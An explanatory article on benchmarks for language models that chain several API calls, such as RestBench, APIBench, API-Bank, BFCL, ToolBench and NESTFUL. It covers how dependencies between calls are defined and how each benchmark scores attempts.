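# Benchmarks for language models that chain several API calls: how they differ from single-call benchmarks and how they are scored

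## What it means to chain API calls

A language model can use other software by writing requests as text. A program sends each request to a service, such as a film database or a music player, and adds the reply to the model's input. Researchers call this tool use or function calling, and they measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. In the simplest benchmarks, each task takes one correct request. In others, a task takes several, and often the model cannot write the second request until it has a value from the reply to the first. These tasks are harder for the model and much harder to score.

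### Calls, endpoints and replies

An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that a program offers to other programs. Many benchmarks use web APIs, which programs reach over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. Each operation of a web API is called an endpoint and has a name made up of a method and an address. *API calls*, a developer guide from the music service Spotify, lists four methods: GET retrieves something, POST creates it, PUT changes or replaces it and DELETE removes it. So `GET /search` searches the catalogue, and `POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks` adds tracks to a playlist. The curly braces mark a parameter, a value the caller must supply. Other parameters are sent alongside the address. A search, for example, needs a query and the type of item to look for, such as tracks or albums. An API call is one request to one endpoint with its parameters filled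 in.

The reply is usually in JSON, a text format that arranges data in named fields, which can contain other fields. It comes with a status code, such as 200 for success, 400 for a request the server could not interpret, or 429 for too many requests in a short time.

For a task that takes several calls, the model works in a loop, which *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes formally. At each step, the model picks either a call with its parameters or a special "finish" action that carries the final answer. After a call, the environment returns feedback and may itself have changed (for example, a new playlist now exists). The feedback is added to the history, which the model uses to pick its next action. The number of steps isn't fixed in advance, so the model also decides when to end the loop.

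### A request that takes four calls

RestBench, a benchmark that Song, Xiong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RestGPT*, has a task in which a Spotify user asks for a playlist of three Mariah Carey songs with the name "Love Mariah". Human annotators recorded a gold path for it, meaning a reference series of calls that satisfies the request:

1. Look for songs by Mariah Carey, with `GET /search`.
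2. Find out who is logged in, with `GET /me`.
3. Create the playlist, with `POST /users/{user_id}/playlists`.
4. Put the songs into it, with `POST /playlists/{playlist_id}/tracks`.

The search returns tracks and their ids. `GET /me` returns the logged-in user's profile, which includes a user id. The third call creates the playlist, with the user id in its address and the name "Love Mariah" in its body. It returns the id of the new playlist, which stays empty until someone adds tracks, according to Spotify's *Create Playlist* page. The fourth call adds the tracks, with the playlist id in its address and the track ids in its body. According to Spotify's *Add Items to Playlist* page, one such call can add up to 100 items, so a single call is enough for all three songs.

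A call has a dependency on another call when it needs that call's output. This path has three dependencies. The call that creates the playlist needs the user id from `GET /me`, and the last call needs both the new playlist's id and the track identifiers from the search. The search can run first, second or third, because only the last call uses its result, so there are three workable orders for the four calls.

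The path length is four, but the longest run of dependent calls has only three: get the user id, create the playlist, and add the tracks. Two dependencies join these calls, and the search is not part of this run. Researchers call this longest run the nesting depth of a task.

The same measurements apply to a math task in NESTFUL, a benchmark for nested calls by Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024). The task is to find the average of the numbers between 6 and 34 that are divisible by 5. Its gold path adds 4 to 6, subtracts 4 from 34, adds the two results and divides by 2. This path also has four calls, three dependencies and a longest run of three calls. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), who work through this task in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, give its longest path as two because they count links instead of calls. Depths from different papers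 are therefore comparable only when they are measured in the same unit.

Path length and depth depend on the API as well as on the request. In early 2026 Spotify replaced both POST endpoints of the "Love Mariah" path for apps in its Development Mode, as Spotify's *February 2026 Web API Dev Mode Changes* explains. These apps now create a playlist with `POST /me/playlists`, which needs no user id, so they can skip `GET /me`. They add tracks through an address that ends in `/items`. The same request now takes them three calls, with a longest run of two. Apps with Spotify's extended quota keep the old endpoints.

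### One call, several calls, chained calls, several turns

Xu and colleagues rightly complain that the field uses its terms loosely. Terms like "multi-step" or "complex" tool use often cover four different things. Popescu and colleagues clearly separate three of them by describing a solution as a set of calls plus a set of dependencies between those calls. A single-call task has one call. A task with independent calls has several calls and no dependencies. A chained (or nested) task has at least one dependency between calls.

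RestBench contains some tasks with independent calls. One user asks Spotify to set the volume to 60 and skip to the next track, which takes two calls, neither of which uses the other's output. *SimpleTool* (2026) gives the example of asking a phone to turn on the flashlight and show the nearest bookstore on the map. The model has to identify both tasks and give each the right parameters, but it can write both calls before it has seen any reply. The RestBench request for the director of today's most trending movie also takes two calls, but the second requires the film's id, which only the first can supply. Path length alone doesn't distinguish this request from the volume request.

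Names of benchmark categories can mislead. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), has a single-turn category called "Multiple". Popescu and colleagues point out that the word refers to the number of functions available. The model picks one and calls it once. The categories that require several calls have "Parallel" in their names, and their calls are all independent. One example asks the model to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15, which takes two calls to the same function. Basu and colleagues built NESTFUL because they found that existing benchmarks mostly treated a sequence as a list of isolated calls, in which no call used another's output.

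The fourth thing, several turns of conversation, is separate from chaining. A turn is one message from the user and whatever the system does before the next message. The "Love Mariah" example takes one turn and four calls. A user who asks for the name of the current song and later asks for less volume has taken two turns, with one call in each and no chain. A chain can also span turns. If the owner of the "Love Mariah" playlist later asks for a fourth song, the model needs the playlist id from the earlier turn.

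Conversation adds other difficulties, such as deciding when to check with the user before acting. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *CAREFUL-Bench* that the scripted user in BFCL's multi-turn part never answers a proposal. A model that asks for permission before deleting something or making a payment therefore fails the turn. This is a flaw in a test of conversation, but it has little to do with chaining.

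*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) uses "turn" in a second sense, counting the model's turns rather than the user's. A chain of two functions takes two turns if the model writes each call as JSON, since it must wait for the first result, but one turn if it writes a short script that passes the first result to the second function. NESTFUL also lets a model write out a whole chain before any of it runs, because each call has a label and a later call can refer to an earlier result as `$var_1.result$`. Such a test requires the model to get the dependencies right, but not to look at a reply and decide what to do about it.

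### What a chain adds to the test

A single call tests whether a model can choose the right endpoint and fill in its parameters. When the model chains calls to a live service, it has to do this at each step, and several new things can go wrong.

A model that chains API calls has to choose the next step. RestGPT, which Song and colleagues tested on RestBench, divides the work among several prompted models: a planner that states the next sub-task in plain words, a selector that picks the endpoint, and an executor that makes the call and extracts the result. Most of its errors occurred in the planner and the selector. The researchers also tested simpler methods with the same underlying model, text-davinci-003, and the same executor. A method that wrote its entire plan before making any call satisfied 14.5% of the Spotify requests, while ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and calls and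 so can adjust to each reply, satisfied 54.5%. The two methods differ in other ways, so seeing the replies may not explain the whole gap, but one failed plan shows the problem with planning every call in advance: it used the user id in a call before any call had obtained it.

The model then has to copy values correctly from one call to the next. A Spotify id is a string like `3cEYpjA9oz9GiPac4AsH4n`, which the model cannot work out from the request and must copy exactly. It must also pick the right id, because in the reply documented on Spotify's *Search for Item* page, every track has its own id, and so do its album and artists. The call that adds items to a playlist accepts tracks and podcast episodes but not albums. Sometimes a model skips the lookup and invents a value. When asked for a photo from a particular episode of *The Witcher*, RestGPT made up the id of the series, and the attempt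 failed.

Long replies make this harder. One reply that Song and colleagues reproduce has 694 lines of JSON, most of them irrelevant to the request. RestGPT uses the API's documentation to write a few lines of Python that extract the field it needs. When the researchers removed this step and had the model read the JSON directly, success on Spotify fell from 72.7% to 47.3%. That model could only take short inputs, so long replies are probably less of an obstacle for current models.

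When a call fails, the right response depends on why. If a program asks for a track that does not exist, Spotify returns code 400 and the message "invalid id". Repeating the call is useless, so the model has to go back and find where the id came from. With code 429, the model only has to wait and try again. A call that succeeds without doing the job is harder to handle because there is no error message. RestGPT's planner has a "continue" signal for this. In one playlist task, the playlist still did not exist after a step, so the planner sent the selector back to pick another endpoint.

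Finally, the model has to stop once it has met the request. RestGPT's planner sometimes lost track of its goal after several rounds and quit early. Continuing too long can do just as much harm. When a user asked for the name of the song that was playing, the first call returned the right answer, "LOVE Destiny". The planner then looked up the same song again, but the code that read the second reply took the name of the album, and the system told the user that the song was "A BEST". Song and colleagues found ChatGPT especially prone to continuing after it had met the request.

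### Many correct paths

A scorer can often check a single call by comparing it with a correct answer written in advance. Chained calls are harder to score this way because different chains can fulfil the same request. For "Love Mariah", the annotators wrote down one path, but the same four calls work in three orders. A model could also search for each song separately or add the songs one at a time, either of which takes six calls instead of four. It could also find the songs through the singer's albums. The request doesn't specify which three songs to include, so two correct runs may make different calls and produce playlists with no track in common.

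For other requests, the answer can change while the sequence of calls that finds it stays the same. The same two calls find the director of the most trending movie each day, but the name may be different tomorrow. Song and colleagues give this as their reason for recording call paths instead of answers in RestBench.

A scorer can instead check only the service's final state, but this also loses information. BFCL's multi-turn checker works this way, and Kovalenko and Redchych object that it does not penalize extra calls. A model that created "Love Mariah" three times and deleted two of the copies would score the same as a model that created it once.

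## How single-call benchmarks score an answer

Even when a request takes only one call, a scoring program needs rules for comparing the answer with the expected call. Two calls can look different but do the same thing, some parameters matter more than others, and a wrong answer may name a real operation or one that does not exist.

### APIBench

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark APIBench and a language model, also called Gorilla, trained to write API calls. Each call is a line of Python, not a request to a web service like Spotify's, and it loads a ready-made machine-learning model from one of three public collections: HuggingFace, TorchHub and TensorHub (short for TensorFlow Hub). If a user wants to sort photographs by what they show, the right answer is the line that loads a suitable image classifier.

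HuggingFace hosted about 200,000 models at the time, many with poor documentation, so the researchers took only the 20 most popular in each task category, 925 in all. They also kept 626 models from TensorHub and 94 from TorchHub, for a total of 1,645. The paper also gives 696 and 95 for these two collections, but those numbers don't fit the total. For each model, the researchers made a JSON record with its task category, the call that loads it, the call's arguments and its reported performance.

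GPT-4 then wrote ten instructions for each record. Its prompt contained the documentation, three sample instructions, and a direction not to mention the API's name or give hints. The researchers wrote only 18 samples by hand, six for each collection. Every test item pairs one instruction with one expected call. In one instruction, an engineer at Uber wants to pick out pedestrians and cars in a street scene, and the expected call loads a model called HybridNets from TorchHub.

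Patil and colleagues check a call by identifying which record in their database it refers to, without running it. They argue that running the code on test cases doesn't work well here. More than 40 of the available models can classify images, and a single family, DenseNet, comes in four configurations, so test cases can't easily show whether the chosen model is equivalent to the expected one.

### Syntax-tree matching, step by step

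The method relies on the abstract syntax tree, or AST, which is the structure a parser finds in a piece of code. For a function call, the tree has the function at its root and the arguments as branches. Suppose the model answers with this line:

`torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`

The scorer then works as follows:

1. It parses the answer into a tree. Spacing and the style of quotation marks disappear at this step.
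2. It finds the part of the tree whose root is a loading function, here `torch.hub.load`. Any other code in the answer drops out.
3. It reads the arguments that identify the model. For TorchHub these are `repo_or_dir`, the place where the model is stored (`pytorch/vision`), and `model`, its name (`densenet121`).
4. It ignores `pretrained=True`, because that argument is optional.
5. It looks for a record with the same function and the same two arguments.

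If the call matches the expected record, the answer is correct. If it matches a different record, meaning a real API but the wrong one, Patil and colleagues count an error. If it matches no record, they count a hallucination. For example, if the expected model is `densenet121`, a call that loads another real classifier from the database is an error, and a call that loads an invented `densenet500` is a hallucination.

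The arguments to check differ by collection. For TensorHub, the only one is the model's address. HuggingFace calls must name a model too, unless they use the `pipeline` function, which can select a model based on the task.

Under these rules, the scorer would accept a call with `pretrained=False`, even though it loads the network without its trained weights, making it useless for classification. It would also reject a call that loads a different but suitable classifier, because each instruction has only one expected call.

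This definition of a hallucination also works only if the database is complete. The HuggingFace part covers fewer than 1% of the models on the site, so a call to a real model could be counted as a hallucination. For language models other than Gorilla, the researchers therefore checked only whether a HuggingFace answer named the right task category, which amounts to a multiple-choice question. They applied the stricter test to Gorilla.

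### What APIBench found in 2023

The researchers tested each language model "zero-shot", which here means they gave it the instruction without any documentation. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer for GPT-4 (March 2023 version) and Gorilla.

| Collection | Model | Correct | Wrong call | Hallucinated call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchHub | GPT-4 | 38.7 | 24.7 | 36.6 |
| TorchHub | Gorilla | 59.1 | 33.9 | 7.0 |
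| TensorHub | GPT-4 | 18.2 | 3.1 | 78.7 |
| TensorHub | Gorilla | 83.8 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| HuggingFace | GPT-4 | 19.8 | 43.0 | 37.2 |
| HuggingFace | Gorilla | 71.7 | 17.4 | 11.0 |

Gorilla was a small model based on Meta's LLaMA-7B, and its lead over GPT-4 drew attention, but the comparison favoured it. The researchers split their pairs of instructions and calls into a training set and a test set, so the test could include calls that Gorilla had already learned from other instructions. GPT-4 had to recall the exact names of models from its general training. GPT-3.5's results suggest how much this mattered. On TensorHub, it scored 41.8% from memory and 95.0% when the prompt included the right model's documentation.

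The documentation helped less on TorchHub. Even with the right page in the prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gorilla all gave a wrong call about a third of the time (between 32% and 33.3%). Such similar error rates across four different models are odd when the prompt contains the answer, so some of the expected calls may be wrong, or the matching may be faulty.

A single call can still require reasoning, as in the part of the test where the user sets a minimum accuracy. If the user wants an image classifier that scores at least 80% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, a correct answer could call ResNeXt-101 (84.2%) but not MobileNetV2 (71.9%). With constraints like this, Gorilla got 47.9% right zero-shot, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got 43.7%.

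Patil and colleagues explain that matching is enough to identify the API "since we only consider one API call in this paper".

### API-Bank runs the calls

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 73 working APIs for *API-Bank*, covering tasks such as reminders, user accounts and hotel bookings. Annotators wrote 314 dialogues that contain 753 calls. The hardest of the three levels requires a series of calls, but the largest part of the benchmark tests whether a model can make the right call when it already has the API's description.

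Before each evaluation, the system resets its databases to their default contents. It then runs the model's call and compares its effect with the annotated call's. The model's call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes and returns the same result. Accuracy is the share of the model's calls that are correct.

Both conditions are useful. In one dialogue, the correct call adds a reminder about a sales report for 3 pm on 5 January. A call that set the reminder for 4 pm might also return "success", but it would fail because it would leave a different entry in the database. API-Bank's calculator gives 48 for both `(5+3)*6` and `6*(5+3)`, so either should pass, but a scorer that compared the arguments as text would reject one of them.

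A benchmark whose APIs run takes more work to build. Engineers spent 98 person-days writing the 73 APIs, and each dialogue cost about $8 to annotate. APIBench covers over twenty times as many calls because none of them had to run.

API-Bank and APIBench also define "hallucination" differently. In API-Bank's error analysis, a call is a hallucination if its API name differs from the one in the annotated call. Choosing a real but incorrect API is therefore a hallucination in API-Bank but an ordinary error in APIBench, so their hallucination rates are not comparable.

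API-Bank grades the written reply to the user separately, using ROUGE-L. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that the reply shares with a reference reply, in the same order but with gaps allowed. It is a weak test of correctness. If the reference is "Your reminder is set for 3 pm", the wrong reply "Your reminder is set for 4 pm" matches six of its seven words, while a correct reply in different words scores low. Overall, GPT-4 made more correct calls than GPT-3.5 (60.2% against 47.2%) but got a lower ROUGE-L score (0.39 against 0.43). The lower score probably reflects how GPT-4 phrased its replies more than what it told the user.

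### The single-turn categories of BFCL

The group behind Gorilla later built the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). According to Salesforce, which has worked with the group on an audio version, the Berkeley researchers had trained their own models to call functions and needed a way to measure how well models did it. The first version of BFCL used syntax-tree matching. The second added functions and prompts contributed by hobbyists and companies, and the third added tasks with several turns.

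Unlike APIBench, BFCL describes the available functions in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to remember their names. The model has to choose a function and fill in its parameters. The scorer parses the answer and checks the function, the parameters and their types.

Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the evaluation software, divides the single-turn tests into "Non-Live" and "Live" groups. Both contain the same main categories:

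- **Simple:** one function is available and the model calls it once.
- **Multiple:** several functions are available and the model calls one of them.
- **Parallel:** the model calls one function several times.
- **Parallel multiple:** the model makes several calls and has several functions to choose from.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) explains that users contributed the prompts in the "live" categories, and that the scorer parses answers to live and non-live prompts in the same way. Scoring never requires a reply from an API, so the name "live" is misleading. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of data formats for AI agents, left these categories out on the grounds that they rely on public APIs whose replies change.

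Another category, called irrelevance, tests whether a model makes no call when none of the functions fits. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the researchers' model wrongly called a function named `lawsuit_search` when a user wanted to know about traffic laws in Texas. The scorer only checks that the model made no call, so a model that fails to produce calls for any reason can do well. BFCL therefore also has a small relevance category, in which the model should make a call.

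*Close the Loop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why it helps to read relevance and irrelevance scores together. DeepSeek-V3.2-exp scored 93.1% on irrelevance, one of the best results among some 40 models, but only 37.5% on relevance and 15.0% on Parallel. It seems to have often produced no usable call.

### How far the scores are saturated

On most of these categories, small models now score about as high as much larger ones. The scores below are percentages from the same table in *Close the Loop*, which covers version 3 of BFCL. The first four columns are non-live categories.

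| Model | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel multiple | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 88.5 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.5 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 82.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.3 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 59.0 | 81.8 |

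Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.5. Only the smallest model in the table scores clearly lower, and it still does well on irrelevance.

The large models score lowest on Simple, which should be the easiest category. This is probably because the Simple score averages over three programming languages. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one model got 95.5% of the simple Python calls right, so most of the failures are likely in Java and JavaScript. None of the models in *Close the Loop* scored above 78% on Simple, so a category can stop separating good models long before they reach 100%.

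More recent scores show the same pattern. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that on version 4 of BFCL, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.2% and 90.7% on the non-live group, and 80.9% and 83.1% on the live group. On the multi-turn tasks, however, Gemini scored 60.8% and Qwen 35.4%. These models date from 2025, but the test has also changed little. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) notes that in September 2026 the latest release of the evaluation software was still version 2026.3.23, from March.

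Capable models have saturated the non-live categories. The live group and irrelevance leave more room for improvement, but they don't separate small models from large ones much better. Patil and colleagues wrote in their 2025 summary of BFCL that top models "ace the one-shot questions" but still have trouble deciding when not to act.

Some of the remaining differences have little to do with skill. In *Close the Loop*, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.0% on Multiple but 0% on all four parallel categories. A model that chooses functions this well is unlikely to fail every parallel task, so the cause is more likely the way it was connected to the test. For instance, if it made its calls one at a time, a scorer that requires them all in one answer would mark every task wrong. Live Parallel scores also move in steps of 6.25 points, which implies only 16 test items, so a single item can change the models'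 ranking.

BFCL also measures fewer distinct things than it has categories. *BenchScope* (2026) compared the scores of 109 models on 20 BFCL categories and found that they fall into seven groups. Models that do well on simple Python calls also tend to do well on simple Java and JavaScript calls. The irrelevance category forms its own group, which is consistent with the smallest Qwen model's good result.

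### Why the method is popular

Syntax-tree matching needs no accounts with outside services, no test databases and no human or model judge. Patil and colleagues chose it for BFCL because it can cover thousands of functions without running any of them. The method is also repeatable, since the same answer always gets the same score. *Notation Matters* calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, partly because a fixed matching rule avoids the cost and variance of a model judge.

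A repeatable score can still be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026), which presents a system for choosing among models, reports that BFCL's checker rejected some correct answers containing nested data, and lists fixes for the checker. Until the checker is fixed, every model that gives one of these answers loses the same point on every run.

### What a single-call score leaves out

A single-call test could cover the last step of the "Love Mariah" playlist request by giving the model the ids of the playlist and three songs and asking it to write the call that adds them. A model could get this right and still be unable to fulfil the original request, because the test doesn't require it to plan the earlier calls that obtain those ids.

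Calls that use earlier outputs are also difficult to score. In the full task, the playlist gets a new id on every run, so someone writing the expected calls in advance can't know which id belongs in the last one. Syntax-tree matching can only handle such a call if the reference has a placeholder for the id or the scorer skips that argument. If the scorer skips it, it doesn't check whether the model passed the id on correctly.

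Because the call never runs, it can't return an error for the model to recover from. Even in APIBench, loading a model is only the first step, and a user who wants to track animals at the zoo still has to run it on images. The benchmark's records include sample code for this, but the researchers didn't test whether it works.

Single-call benchmarks also barely test a model's ability to decide when to stop making calls. The irrelevance category tests whether the model should make a call at all, and the parallel categories penalize the wrong number of calls. In both, the model decides before it sees any results, so it never has to judge from a reply whether the request is complete.

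The scores confirm that these are separate skills. In *Close the Loop*, Falcon3-10B got 93.5% on Multiple and 88.5% on Parallel but only 6.5% on the basic multi-turn tasks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a model that, after further training, lost 57 points on BFCL's non-live group but gained 9.5 points on the same multi-turn tasks. The multi-turn tasks test conversation as well as series of calls, so chaining can't account for all of the difference.

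## How multi-call requests are written, and which benchmarks require chaining

A request that needs several calls is hard to write because the writer has to know which endpoints exist, what each returns, and which of those values another endpoint accepts. Most benchmark makers therefore start with some endpoints, or a finished series of calls, and then have a person or a language model write a request that would need them. Whether the calls form a chain or just a list depends largely on what the writer knows about how the endpoints connect.

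### Requests written by people

For RestBench, Song and colleagues used 54 endpoints from the film database TMDB and 40 from Spotify. Six experts wrote requests for different combinations of these endpoints, along with the gold path for each. Two more experts checked their work. The test set has 100 requests for TMDB and 57 for Spotify.

One TMDB request asks how many movies Sofia Coppola has directed. RestGPT solved it with two calls. The first, `GET /search/person`, returned her id, 1769, and the second used that id to fetch her film credits. TMDB identifies people and films by number, but users refer to them by name, so a request about a named person or film tends to start with a search for the id that the next call needs. The experts therefore probably wrote many chained requests without trying to, although in some RestBench requests, like the one about volume and skipping a song, no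 call depends on another.

API-Bank's annotators wrote whole dialogues at three levels. At the lowest level, the model has the API's description and only needs to call the API. At the middle level, it must first find the API with a keyword search. At the highest level, it must also plan which calls to make. For example, a user travelling from Shanghai to Beijing for a week wants a route, flights, tickets and hotels, and all the booking dates have to fit together.

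Li and colleagues started with 400 dialogues and discarded 21.5%, leaving 314. At $8 per dialogue, the 400 would have cost $3,200, or about $10 for each one kept. In an earlier version of the benchmark, ChatGPT wrote the dialogues and people corrected them. That was less work for the annotators, but the researchers discarded about half of ChatGPT's dialogues, including ones whose calls used information nobody had mentioned.

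Many API-Bank tasks require the model to chain calls. Any API that changes a user's personal data requires a token, a random 18-character string that the model gets by calling `GetUserToken` with the user's name and password. To book a meeting, for example, the model can't guess the token, so it has to call `GetUserToken` and then pass the result to `AddMeeting`.

A benchmark whose dialogues contain chained calls doesn't always test chaining. At the two lower levels of the early version, the model received the recorded conversation up to a certain point and had to produce only the next call. If it got one call wrong, it still started the next one from the correct history. It had to build on its own earlier calls only at the planning level.

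### Requests written by a language model

People can write a few hundred good tasks, but training a model takes many thousands. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, had ChatGPT write the requests for their dataset, ToolBench. The requests use endpoints from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer APIs. RapidAPI groups endpoints into "tools"; a whole service like Spotify would be one tool. The researchers collected 10,853 tools with 53,190 endpoints, then removed endpoints that didn't work, were slow, or returned useless replies such as the source code of a web page. This left 3,451 tools with 16,464 endpoints.

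ToolLLM samples RapidAPI endpoints in three ways. For the single-tool set, it takes one tool at a time. For the two multi-tool sets, it draws two to five tools from the same category, such as sports or weather, or from the same "collection", a narrower grouping, and takes at most three endpoints from each tool. It draws from these groups because few tools on RapidAPI are related, so no natural request would cover a random selection.

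ChatGPT received the documentation of the sampled endpoints and three examples written by human experts. It wrote ten requests at a time and listed the endpoints each would use. Every request had to be at least thirty words long and use two to five endpoints. After removing requests that listed endpoints outside the sample, the researchers had 87,413 requests for a single tool, 84,815 that combined tools from the same category, and 25,251 that combined tools from the same collection.

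ChatGPT also found the paths, by trying to fulfil each request with real calls. With ReAct, the method that alternates between reasoning and calls, one bad call could trap the model in a loop of failures. Qin and colleagues used a depth-first search instead:

1. The model makes a call, reads the reply and chooses the next call, going deeper along one path.
2. If it gets stuck, it calls a special function to give up on that path.
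3. The program goes back to an earlier point, shows the model what it has already tried there and asks for something different.
4. The search ends as soon as one path leads to a final answer.

In a trial with ChatGPT, the search raised the share of requests judged successful from 35.3% to 63.8%. Part of the gain came from making more attempts, since ReAct reached 44.5% when it was repeated until it cost as much as the search. The search produced successful paths for 126,486 of the nearly 200,000 requests, and the researchers discarded the rest. The dataset therefore leans towards requests that ChatGPT could fulfil.

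These paths are training data, not gold paths for a test. Qin and colleagues recorded no fixed path for the test requests because replies on RapidAPI change and a request can have any number of valid paths. They had a model grade the attempts instead.

ToolBench's sampling ensures that the tools share a topic, but not that one can use another's output. Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) tried to build these dependencies into *TaskBench* by sampling from a graph that links two tools when one can depend on the other. They sampled single tools, chains, and branching structures in which a tool may need the output of several others. The ratio was 3:7:8, so about a sixth of the samples were single tools.

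GPT-4 received the sampled piece, wrote a request to fit it, and then filled in the steps and parameters. Shen and colleagues call this "back-instruct". Either a language model or fixed rules checked that the result had the same tools and links as the sampled piece, and human experts reviewed the requests. The benchmark has 17,331 samples.

Showing GPT-4 the links seems to have made the requests more natural. Three experts rated naturalness from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.89 with the links and 3.44 when GPT-4 saw the same kind of sample without them.

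The meaning of a link varies across TaskBench's three graphs, which cover 23 AI tools from Hugging Face, 40 multimedia tools, and 40 everyday services such as web search and shopping. In the AI and multimedia graphs, two tools are linked if the output of one is the right type of input for the other. A tool that produces an image, for example, can feed a tool that accepts one. In the graph of everyday services, a link only means that one service can come after another. Its 1,560 links (40 × 39) connect every service to every other in both directions, so a "chain" sampled from it is an arbitrary order of steps. GPT-4 may have made one step use the result of the previous one, but the graph did not require it.

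### Existing solutions turned into calls

Basu and colleagues avoided this problem in NESTFUL by starting from material in which the dependencies already existed. Most of it comes from MathQA, a set of math word problems whose solutions are written as series of operations. One problem is about an artist who wants to paint a circle on a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The circle should cover half the poster, and the question is what its radius must be. The solution becomes four calls:

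1. `square_area` of 3.4 gives the area of the poster.
2. `divide` by 2 gives the area of the circle.
3. `divide` by pi gives the square of the radius.
4. `sqrt` gives the radius, about 1.36 feet.

The calls form a single chain, since each call after the first needs the result of the one before it. The researchers wrote descriptions and code for 40 operations, ran every converted solution, and dropped those that didn't produce MathQA's answer. This left 1,415 tasks with an average of 5.1 calls each.

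The other 446 tasks use ordinary Python functions, such as one that rotates the items in a list. The language model Mixtral-8x22B generated the requests and calls from ten examples. A program rejected any sequence in which no call used another call's output. These tasks draw on more than 881 functions but average only 2.1 calls each. Since a chain needs at least two calls, nearly all the tasks must have exactly two.

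All of NESTFUL's tasks therefore have at least one dependency. The Python answers are less trustworthy than the math answers, which come from MathQA. People had validated MathQA's answers before anyone converted the solutions into calls, so a wrong conversion would usually produce a different answer. For the Python tasks, the researchers ran the generated calls and recorded the output as the correct answer, which shows that the calls run but not that they do what the user requested.

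The table compares the five methods.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Writer of the requests | Size | Does the method guarantee a dependency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RestBench | Combinations of endpoints | Six experts | 157 test tasks | No, but ids make dependencies likely |
| API-Bank | APIs built for the benchmark | Annotators | 314 dialogues | Only where an API needs a token |
| ToolBench | Endpoints sampled from RapidAPI | ChatGPT | 126,486 requests with paths | No |
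| TaskBench | Pieces of a tool graph | GPT-4 | 17,331 samples | Not for single tools or everyday services |
| NESTFUL | Math solutions and Python functions | MathQA's authors and Mixtral | 1,861 tasks | Yes |

### Two benchmarks called ToolBench

*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, May 2023) introduced another benchmark called ToolBench, which has eight tasks and 795 test cases. It shares only its name and general subject with the ToolBench of Qin and colleagues.

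The eight tasks in this ToolBench include single calls, several calls written together, and chains that depend on replies. Open Weather and The Cat API need one call per request. Home Search, which looks for houses on sale, needs several, but the model writes them all at once without seeing a reply. In WebShop, an imitation of an online shop, the model has to read each page before it acts, because it needs the id of the button to click next. Two benchmarks are called "ToolBench", so describing "ToolBench" as just one of these types could be right about part of one benchmark and wrong about the other.

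*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is a third work that adds to the confusion. It is a long survey that also tests two language models on 18 tools, and its first author, Yujia Qin, is also the first author of *ToolLLM*. The survey's tests are separate from ToolBench and came first.

### Did earlier benchmarks need only one API?

Song and colleagues claim, when introducing RestBench, that earlier benchmarks mainly use requests that need a single API, and they cite API-Bank, Gorilla and the survey of tool learning. Their references include neither of the two benchmarks named ToolBench, though readers could easily mistake the survey citation for one of them.

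The claim holds for Gorilla's APIBench, where each test item has one expected call.

API-Bank only partly fits the description of a mainly single-call benchmark. In the final version, 50 of the 314 dialogues, or 16%, require the model to plan several calls. Li and colleagues also count 363 turns with a single call and 122 with more than one. If these turns account for all 753 calls in the benchmark, the multi-call turns average just over three calls each and contain roughly half of all the calls.

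The claim was fairer when Song and colleagues first made the comparison, because the early API-Bank had only eight planning scenarios, against 264 dialogues at the two lower levels. The first version of the RestGPT paper lists API-Bank with 53 APIs, the number in the early API-Bank. The later version has 73.

The survey tests one tool at a time, but some of its tasks require several calls. A tool can have many endpoints. The chemistry tool has four, some of which look up a chemical's identification number from its name or written structure, while others use that number to look up its properties. A question about the properties of a named chemical therefore takes a chain of two calls, like the question about Sofia Coppola. The survey also includes WebShop and a household simulation in which a model might have to find a spatula, clean it and put it in a drawer.

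The claim can't have been about the ToolBench in *ToolLLM*, which came out after the first version of the RestGPT paper. It would clearly be false of that benchmark, because two of its three sets of requests require several tools, and even for the single-tool set, the prompt given to ChatGPT included the rule that a request using only one call "will not be accepted".

Qin and colleagues criticized earlier work, as the RestGPT paper did, but they applied a different standard. They said that work was confined to requests that involve a single tool. All of RestBench's requests stay within one service, TMDB or Spotify, so "Love Mariah" is a single-tool request under the RapidAPI definition, even though it takes four calls and has three dependencies.

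### Several calls without a chain

Some requests need several tools, but no call depends on another's output. ToolBench's prompts encouraged ChatGPT to write requests like this by instructing it to include the input parameters for every call in the request, and to make up details such as an address, an IP address or coordinates where necessary. For example, ChatGPT was supposed to invent a company name instead of writing "my company".

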